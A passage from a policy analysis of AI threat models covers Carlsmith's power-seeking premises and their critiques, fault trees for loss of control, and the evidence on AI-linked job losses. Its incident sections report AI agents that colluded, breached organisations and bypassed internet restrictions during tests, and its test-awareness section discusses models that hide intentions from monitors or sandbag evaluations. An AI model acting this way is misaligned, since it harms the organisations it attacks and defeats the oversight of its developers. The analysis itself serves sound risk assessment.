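Scenario scrutiny also shows that embedded evaluators depend on a further rule about what happens after a bad finding. Suppose an evaluator at OpenBrain reports that Agent-4 has made research 50 times faster and that nobody can tell whether it is safe. OpenBrain already knows this, and its competitor DeepCent is still two months behind. The report changes the outcome only if it reaches someone with the power to stop OpenBrain and a reason to do so.

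*Deliberate pacing* is meant to supply such a rule. Its first assumption is that rivals slow down too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and called for a mechanism that several developers in different countries could verify. The AI Futures Project went back and added a verification programme because of this assumption.

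Pacing also needs a way to control progress, and the obvious one is a cap on computing power. As with export controls on chips, a cap works only if better algorithms can't make up for the missing computing power, and economists still disagree about whether they can. Evidence against a computing bottleneck would therefore suggest that pacing is more urgent but also harder to achieve, because runaway progress would be more likely and a cap less effective.

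Governments would also have to choose a trigger value. Fifteen per cent more research effort per ECI point would be too high, because the acceleration could already sustain itself by then. A lower value would leave time to negotiate but cause more false alarms. Slowing down reduces the risk only if companies use the time to improve oversight. In one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The company calls this a conservative estimate, and some safety research relies more on people than on computers, but a slowdown would reduce the risk more if safety work received a larger share.

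| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | Tests can still tell the strongest models apart | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds | METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| AI automates research | Company records show who did the work | Regular publication of automation figures | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) |
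| Progress speeds up | Evaluators can see and report the evidence, and someone acts on it | Embedded evaluators | Gain in research effort per ECI point, against a threshold of about 15% | About 9%, probably too high (2026) |
| Developers race | Rivals slow down too, and each can check the others | Verified pause or slower pace | Readiness of verification technology | Much of it did not exist (October 2025) |
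| Oversight falls behind | Automatic monitors catch what people no longer read | Monitoring of AI agents | Flagged transcripts that reach a person at Anthropic | About 50 of 100,000 a week (2026) |

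## Loss of control: a chain with no attacker and no past record

The danger at the end of *AI 2027* is that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people can no longer stop them. This is called *loss of control*, and faster AI research is one possible cause. It can happen without anyone in the chain intending harm. Because it has never happened, analysts have no ransom payments or past attacks to check their estimates against. Jackson and colleagues note that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that specialists disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them.

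### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates probabilities for the chain despite the lack of a past record. It concerns *APS systems*, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or hacking), make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and understand what they could do with power over people. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

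| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
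| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, loosely, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building dangerous ones that developers would still deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any situation, because developers select systems that behave well on some measure without directly choosing what the systems aim at. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should expose many systems that would behave badly in those situations. For the premise to hold, dangerous systems have to deceive their testers, or developers have to misjudge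 the danger or accept it under pressure from competitors.

The doubts about premises 4 and 5 mostly concern how people would respond. Carlsmith expects *warning shots*, smaller failures that give companies and governments a reason to act before a very large one. Even $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of disempowering humanity.

Since the result is a product, doubling any one premise doubles it. The changes below are invented.

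| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 is certain | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 are certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each rise by ten points | 12.0% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each fall by ten points | 1.8% |

Small disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the overall probability. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had in mind.

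In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but left the published figures for the premises unchanged. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the other published figures would give slightly less than 10 per cent. The revision therefore probably reflects more concern about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

### Whether many stages make the answer too low

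Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* starts from a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that APS systems become possible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigns them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares assigns them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

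Soares thinks even 77 per cent is probably too low, partly because of the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who divide an argument into many stages tend to underestimate the probability of its conclusion. When they estimate a later stage, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat related stages as independent. They may also be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90 per cent can't give a six-stage argument more than 53 per cent, but could give the same argument 73 per cent if it were divided into three stages.

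Carlsmith acknowledges both biases. He also accepts that the six premises give only a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all of them, and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate. But he answers that a short argument can leave necessary conditions unstated. He tried to check for the bias with a three-premise version, but the check is weak because, as he admits, he was by then used to his original figures.

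A panel of superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 provides better evidence. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but when asked for the probability of all six together, their median was 1 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Correcting a fivefold error would still leave their estimate far below Soares's.

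Most of the difference between Carlsmith's and Soares's results comes from the figures they give the premises. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's figure for the first of the three, his result would rise to 6 per cent. Adopting only the second figure would raise it to 12 per cent, and adopting only the third would raise it to 22 per cent. They therefore disagree most about what happens once dangerous systems exist.

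Soares expects that an AI system with good enough reasoning could quickly gain an irreversible advantage. He argues that such abilities arrive suddenly, because 90 per cent of a design for a decisive technology does not give its owner 90 per cent of the power. Carlsmith replies that early aeroplanes were poor and improved over decades. He also finds takeover stories harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Carlsmith about this stage. They gave premises 1 to 3 higher probabilities than he did, but put premise 4 at 25 per cent and premise 5 at 5 per cent.

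Which policies are worth having depends on this crux. A law requiring companies to report failures could give governments years to respond if failures grow slowly, but it would achieve little if Soares is right, because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

### Whether the premises are granted too readily

The philosopher David Thorstad objects from the other direction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea behind premises 3 and 4, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so that AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. He argues that this runs together three claims of increasing strength:

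- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its supporters mostly defend the first. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise have a use for power and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

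Supporters often reply that a misaligned system would lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Some real systems have learned the wrong goal, such as one trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys instead. But many of these systems are very simple, and he thinks none is nearly as misaligned as the argument requires. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

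The GPT-4o exchange is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. It shows that a model can recognise an outrageous plan described to it, but not how a model will act during a long task when breaking a rule would help. Premise 4 also requires only that some deployed systems seek power, so one careless developer could make it true. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is still useful, because evidence for the weaker ones is easy to mistake for evidence of the strongest. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking do not establish the strongest claim.

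Someone persuaded by Thorstad might lower premise 3 to 10 per cent and premise 4 to 20 per cent, reducing Carlsmith's total to 0.4 per cent. A government can't use estimates ranging from 0.4 to 77 per cent to decide how much to spend. The chain is more useful for finding where a measure would act and what evidence would show that the measure works.

### Attaching measures to the chain

The first detailed diagram of this kind predates Carlsmith's report. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. At the top is a global catastrophe. Below it, an AND gate joins six conditions:

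- Self-improvement to that level is possible.
- People build a system that can begin the process.
- Attempts to contain the system fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum connected five measures to the branches they would affect. Boards that review risky research could stop dangerous projects or require containment. Safety research could make safe goals more likely. Restrictions built into an AI system could stop it from escaping, and so could other AI systems assigned to police it. The fifth measure, enhancing human abilities, would help only if the AI's self-improvement were slow enough for people to keep up. Readers would miss that limit in a plain list of the measures.

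They assigned no probabilities, and for some gates they could not say whether AND or OR was correct. For example, they did not know whether safe goals require measures both before and during self-improvement, or whether either would be enough. Suppose each kind of measure has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other. If either is enough, goals are unsafe only if both fail, and the chance of that is 9 per cent. If both are necessary, a single failure makes goals unsafe, and the chance is 51 per cent. A more accurate estimate than 30 per cent would not settle which case is right, so the structure of the tree can matter more than its probabilities.

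Their tree covers only catastrophes that start with self-improvement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has separate diagrams for sudden and gradual loss of control.

In the sudden case, a single superintelligent system carries out a plan that kills everyone. Almost all the measures come before the system exists, such as halting development when AI gets close to dangerous levels of automated research. In the gradual case, many useful systems replace human workers until people can't afford what they need and lose their autonomy. Nobody wants to ban the useful systems, so most of the measures come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people. (Gradual disempowerment can also happen through institutions, which belongs with the debate over centralising AI development.)

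Chin compares the sudden case to the 1973 military coup in Chile and the gradual one to the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. The crash took minutes, but the markets' dependence on the algorithms had grown over years. These analogies don't show how likely either kind of loss of control is. Chin also acknowledges that each diagram covers one scenario and has no probabilities, and the sudden scenario comes from a work of fiction.

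### What the incidents of 2026 show

Until 2026, most evidence about unauthorised behaviour came from experiments. Then AI agents began to break into real organisations.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

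On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. *Claude models breached 3 organizations* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

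OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

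These incidents strongly support part of premise 1, because agents planned, worked together and got into real companies' systems. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is further evidence of hacking ability at the level the premise describes. It is less clear whether the agents understood what they could do with power over people, which the premise also requires.

Premise 3 has weaker support. Two leading developers failed to keep their agents within limits, which suggests that control is hard. But OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so human instructions and mistakes explain some of what happened. Premise 3 is about systems whose objectives lead them to seek power. It also requires that these systems look attractive to deploy, and OpenAI's tests made GPT-6.1 Astra look unattractive to deploy.

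The July attack counts against Thorstad's bank example. Many of the agents broke into a company, apparently to get information they could use. This supports the claim that agents will pursue something useful even when this harms other people, at least in a setting that rewards hacking. It is weak evidence of whether they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get what they want.

The reported damage was also far below the $1 trillion in premise 4. The incidents were warning shots of the kind Carlsmith expected, and the companies responded with pauses and a cancelled release. We don't yet know whether such responses will last under competition. The incidents do not show that failures would grow into the permanent loss of human power, which is premise 5. Premise 6 is largely an ethical judgement about the resulting future, so no security incident could settle it.

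In the July attack, hundreds of agents acted together within days. This also fits poorly with Chin's two diagrams, which show a sudden case with a single agent and a gradual case with many. A plan that assumes there is one system to shut down, or that there are years to adapt, would not cover a faster and more damaging attack of this kind.

### Matching measures to premises

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It acts on premise 3 by making safe systems easier to build. It assumes that researchers can tell whether a method changed a system's goals or only its behavior under observation.

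One indicator is the *legibility of reasoning*, or how well people can follow a model's reasons from the text it writes before it acts. METR looked at the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour in the July attack, which is useful because the same break-in could have had several motives. But the written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes a model's answer and counting how often the model mentions the hint. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

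*Outside evaluation before release* acts between premises 3 and 4 by preventing the deployment of dangerous systems. It assumes that the tests resemble real use and that a bad result can stop a release. One indicator is the rate of unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra. The institute ran that test with the safeguards off, so the rate doesn't show how the public version behaves.

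A bigger problem for this measure is that the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and the September incident happened during training. Evaluation before release can't prevent harm that occurs earlier. A developer would need to check an agent's abilities and its containment before giving it a demanding test, and keep checking during training. Carlsmith's premise 4 has the same gap because it mentions only deployed systems.

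*Incident reporting* is meant to prompt a response to warning shots, which would make premise 4 less likely. It depends on someone noticing the incident and reporting it soon enough. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring a company to report within three days of discovery would not have shortened that delay. The time between an incident and its discovery is therefore as important an indicator as the number of incidents.

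Counts of unauthorised actions also depend on how many the monitors catch. Suppose agents take 100 such actions in a month and monitors catch 20 per cent. The next month they take only 50, but better monitors catch 60 per cent. The reported count rises from 20 to 30 while the real number falls by half. A government that punished companies for high counts would give them a reason to look less carefully. Planting violations to test what share the monitors catch would make the counts easier to interpret.

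*Emergency response plans* act on premise 5, after a serious failure has begun. They could specify who has authority to disconnect a data centre, which companies to warn, and how to keep essential services running without the affected AI. They assume people can still find and stop every copy of the system.

That makes tests of *self-replication* the relevant early indicator. To replicate, a model has to get computing power, copy its own parameters there, start the copy and keep it running. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time would complete all four in 41 per cent of attempts, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would do so in 81 per cent. A modest rise in the scores for separate steps can therefore double the success rate for the whole sequence, so a trigger value should apply to the whole sequence.

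The software package that ran on 15 systems is a related but much weaker sign. It shows that the effects of an agent's actions can spread beyond the developer's control, but not that the agent itself can spread this way, since a small program can run almost anywhere and a leading AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware.

### Why test awareness weakens the other indicators

All these indicators become less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divided Carlsmith's argument into narrower claims and made it a separate precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment.

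Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 10 per cent of tasks when it believes the task is real, and in 1 per cent when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95 per cent of tests, they will measure about 1.5 per cent. The developer would seem to have nearly halved the rate of unauthorised actions, although both models take them in 10 per cent of real tasks.

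The same effect can distort research. If researchers keep whichever training method gives the best test results, they may select methods that make models better at recognising tests. A model could also deliberately fail a self-replication test, or write harmless reasoning when it expects somebody to read it. Several good results could then have the same cause, so each would add little reassurance to the others.

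Suppose outside evaluation, incident reporting and emergency plans each halve the probability of a different premise in Carlsmith's argument. His total would fall from 5.1 to 0.64 per cent. But suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that a model hides its behaviour well enough to defeat all three safeguards. The total would then be 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 2 per cent, which is about three times the total without that risk. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault disables several safeguards that looked separate.

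Researchers can measure test awareness by giving a model a mixture of tests and real tasks and scoring how well it tells them apart. A poor score is only partly reassuring, because the model's answers may understate its ability to recognise tests. Comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in closely monitored real work is more informative, since a large gap would matter regardless of those answers.

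The incidents also suggest that an agent which assumes it is in an exercise may do things it would avoid if it thought the targets were real. The agents in the July attack seem to have been investigating how their test was scored, apparently acting on the knowledge that they were in one. Anthropic's models breached real organisations in tests that were supposed to be contained. Developers therefore can't make testing safe just by making tests harder to recognise. They also have to make sure that an agent which mistakes real targets for part of a test can't reach them.

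| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (premise 3) | Good behaviour in tests reflects what the system aims at | Alignment research | Test awareness and legibility of reasoning | Agents apparently attacked a company to learn how a test was scored (July 2026) |
| Developers deploy a dangerous system (between premises 3 and 4) | Tests resemble real use, and no serious harm happens before release | Outside evaluation before release | Test runs with an unrequested attack, safeguards off | 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
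| Unintended power-seeking causes very large damage (premise 4) | Developers notice warning shots and report them in time | Incident reporting | Unauthorised actions, and time until the developer discovers them | 9 days from the start of the Hugging Face attack (July 2026) |
| Failures grow until people lose power permanently (premise 5) | People can find and stop every copy | Emergency response plans | Self-replication tests; spread of an agent's code in real incidents | Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, which is not self-replication (2026) |

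## Job losses: telling AI's effect from other causes

Loss of control has no past record, whereas governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. Their figures show that jobs have gone but not why, so the hard part for this threat model is working out whether AI caused the losses.

The chain has six steps:

1. AI models become able to do work that firms pay people for.
2. Firms adopt the models.
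3. The models take over some tasks.
4. Firms hire fewer people or dismiss more.
5. Those people's incomes fall.
6. Governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits, and voters react.

No single event marks the harm. A ransomware victim knows when it lost its files, but a graduate can't know about a vacancy that a firm decided not to open. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. People with lower incomes buy less, which may lead firms to cut more jobs. But a firm with lower costs can cut its prices, sell more and hire. Angry voters may get a law passed that slows adoption, which changes the second step.

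Murray and colleagues don't claim that their ransomware method works for harms as diffuse as job losses, and the method's formula has no term for gains. If AI removes 100 jobs and leads to 90 new ones, the net loss is ten, but the new jobs may go to different people, in different places, several years later.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses data on US firms going back to 1978, argues that job losses show up before job creation. Existing firms can cut jobs at once, while many of the new jobs may come from firms that don't exist yet. Early measurements can therefore exaggerate lasting job losses, though they may still be accurate about the people who need help now.

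### From adoption to finished work

In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of firms surveyed by the US Census Bureau reported using AI, according to Employ America, a policy research group. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports that the share had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the 2023 and 2026 figures can't be compared directly. A question about AI anywhere in a business, for instance, would count more firms than one about AI in making its products, even if no firm had changed how it used AI. Only the rise from 18 to 22 per cent compares answers to the same question. Even that rise is weak evidence about jobs, because a shop owner who drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that has automated a department can both answer yes.

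The best evidence of what happens after people adopt AI comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more changes to code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but their total use in the first three months did not rise.

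Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally at some stage and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI output raises the result by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 per cent.

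A forecast that assumed a 180 per cent rise in coding would lead to a proportional cut in programmers would therefore be far too high. But the bottleneck doesn't protect all programmers equally. If firms value people mainly for reviewing code, they may keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. The study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

### The gap among young workers

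Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for that pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how readily language models could automate their tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

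The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them more often than before. The fourth step in the chain can therefore happen without any dismissals to count.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they don't estimate how much of the gap AI caused. Several findings justify the caution:

- When they compare only the most and least exposed groups, the fall is about 18 percentage points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to about 9. Graduates may have suffered from something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be replacing exactly what they learned at college. The two figures are better read as a range.
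- The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones during the pandemic and lost them again by November 2022. The later fall is on top of that reversal, so it isn't just the end of a boom.
- In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The payroll sample gave 13.2 points for a comparable period. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, so the gap may be smaller across the whole economy.

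### Why graduate unemployment has not followed

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey instead. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education, and compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Comparing summers is necessary because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

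Unemployment among recent college graduates was 6.3 per cent in 2022, 7.8 per cent in 2024 and 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one, the rate was almost two points higher but still had not risen significantly in 2026.

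The payroll gap and the flat unemployment rate can both be right. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57 per cent of the payroll sample's young workers in November 2022, so when those occupations lost 11 per cent of their young workers, the age group lost about 6 per cent of its jobs. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent. The unemployment rate misses part of the fifth step because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse counts as employed. Graduates' earnings several years after college would capture more of it.

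Comparing young people with and without degrees is a weak test of whether AI is causing job losses, because workers without degrees can also be exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes the rise in unemployment in both groups over three years as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. The rise is good evidence of a general slowdown in hiring. But in the payroll data, among occupations that few graduates enter, employment also fell in those most exposed to AI.

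### The remote-work explanation

The main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is working from home. Firms hire beginners partly for the skills they will develop, and beginners learn more slowly and take more effort to supervise when they work apart from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation in *The Broken Ladder*, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the junior share of new hires fell by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level in each country.

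The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be the most suitable for remote work. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. When Lambert and Schindler tested each cause separately, a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five points in the junior share by 2025. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

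Remote work may predict junior hiring better than AI exposure does only because it is easier to measure. AI exposure scores rate what a model could do, which may differ from what firms use it for. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also replaced the remote-work scores with data on firms' job advertising. Among otherwise similar firms and regions, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

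Timing also supports their case. Forked Lightning's newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64 per cent of that rise, or about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points, to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in jobs exposed to remote work, but found no consistent negative effect on pay in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026).

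When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to their payroll data, the fall for the most exposed young workers shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles, and the two teams define juniors differently. Using records of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell where AI mostly replaces tasks, but not where it mostly assists people. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference.

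Remote work probably explains why the decline began. It is a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in June 2026, although firms may take years to adjust their hiring. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and don't rule out strong effects of AI.

### What data would separate the causes

Comparing occupations can help separate AI's effect on junior hiring from that of remote work. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists mostly can't work from home, but AI can do many of their tasks. Family therapists and lawyers can work remotely and have relatively low AI exposure. If junior hiring keeps falling in the first group but not in the second, AI is the likelier cause. Among jobs that can't be done from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth in those more exposed to AI. But few of the most exposed jobs have to be done in person, so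 the test has limited statistical power.

Records of when each firm adopted AI and when it adopted remote work would be better than exposure scores, and would also show whether the two causes interact. Forked Lightning argues that they do, because remote work turned office tasks into written, separable pieces that AI can handle. The figures below are invented.

| Type of firm | Change in junior hires |
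|---|---|
| Neither remote work nor AI | −2% |
| Remote work only | −8% |
| AI only | −4% |
| Both | −20% |

Here AI reduces hiring by two points in firms where everyone comes to the office and by 12 points in firms with remote work, so no single share of the decline can be attributed to AI. In firms with both AI and remote work, reversing either one would bring back most of the lost hires.

Even these records would not be conclusive, since firms choose whether to adopt AI. Financial trouble, for example, might lead a firm both to buy AI tools and to stop hiring beginners. A large employer could give stronger evidence by introducing the tools in randomly chosen offices first and comparing how many beginners those offices hire with how many the others do.

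The right policy depends on what caused the job losses. Lambert and Schindler think there is reason for optimism if remote work played a large role, because managers can learn to train beginners at a distance. They say more dramatic remedies would be necessary if AI were the main cause.

### What each policy assumes

*Retraining* helps only if there are jobs to move into and AI hasn't displaced them by the time the course ends. The 10 per cent growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations suggests that such jobs exist for now, but it doesn't show whether a 50-year-old clerk could get one. A programme open only to people who have lost a job would exclude most of those affected so far, because they were never hired.

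*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. It is meant for temporary losses. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 a year and the scheme covers half the gap for two years, the worker gets $7,500 a year. This helps if pay recovers by the third year, but if AI has permanently lowered the value of the worker's skills, the scheme only postpones half of the loss. It also doesn't cover new graduates, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

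*Taxes on AI profits* are based on the assumption that income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. Suppose a firm replaces $100,000 of wages, on which the government collected 30 per cent, with an AI service that costs $40,000. If the firm keeps the $60,000 it saves and pays 20 per cent tax on it, the government collects $12,000 instead of $30,000, leaving aside any tax the AI supplier pays. A 50 per cent tax on the extra profit would bring the total back to $30,000. But if competitors buy the same service and prices fall, the $60,000 goes to customers, leaving no extra profit to tax. There may also be less to tax than the technology's abilities suggest, as the software figures show.

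Requiring firms to report AI-related dismissals assumes that they can tell which dismissals AI caused. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies and federal agencies report such dismissals to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would also have to report positions they leave unfilled because of AI, which is where AI's effect seems to be, based on the payroll data.

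Suppose a firm planned to hire 50 graduates, then lost a big customer and bought AI agents, and hired 30. It has no record of how many it would have hired without the agents. It may also prefer to blame AI, which can make an ordinary cut look like modernisation, or to blame the lost customer if it fears bad publicity. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Applicants know even less about the cause, although 47 per cent of recent graduates in a survey cited by KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) said AI had already affected hiring in their field. A reporting law would be more useful if it required firms to report facts they do have, such as when they adopted each AI tool and how many people they hired by age and occupation, so that analysts could estimate AI's effect.

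### Triggers that fire late or falsely

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts policies by how severe the disruption becomes. It recommends training grants in nearly any scenario. For moderate disruption, it suggests aid for displaced workers, modelled on a US programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. For the fastest change, it considers national investment funds with stakes in AI. A government would still have to decide which indicators to use, and what levels would place it in each scenario.

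In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money once the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, was half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This trigger would respond to job losses from AI late or never. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so those in the two most exposed groups were at most 5.7 per cent of all employees. An 11 per cent fall in their number is at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs, spread over more than three and a half years. Even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points a year. The rate could rise by 0.4 points every year for a decade, four points in all, without meeting Sahm's condition.

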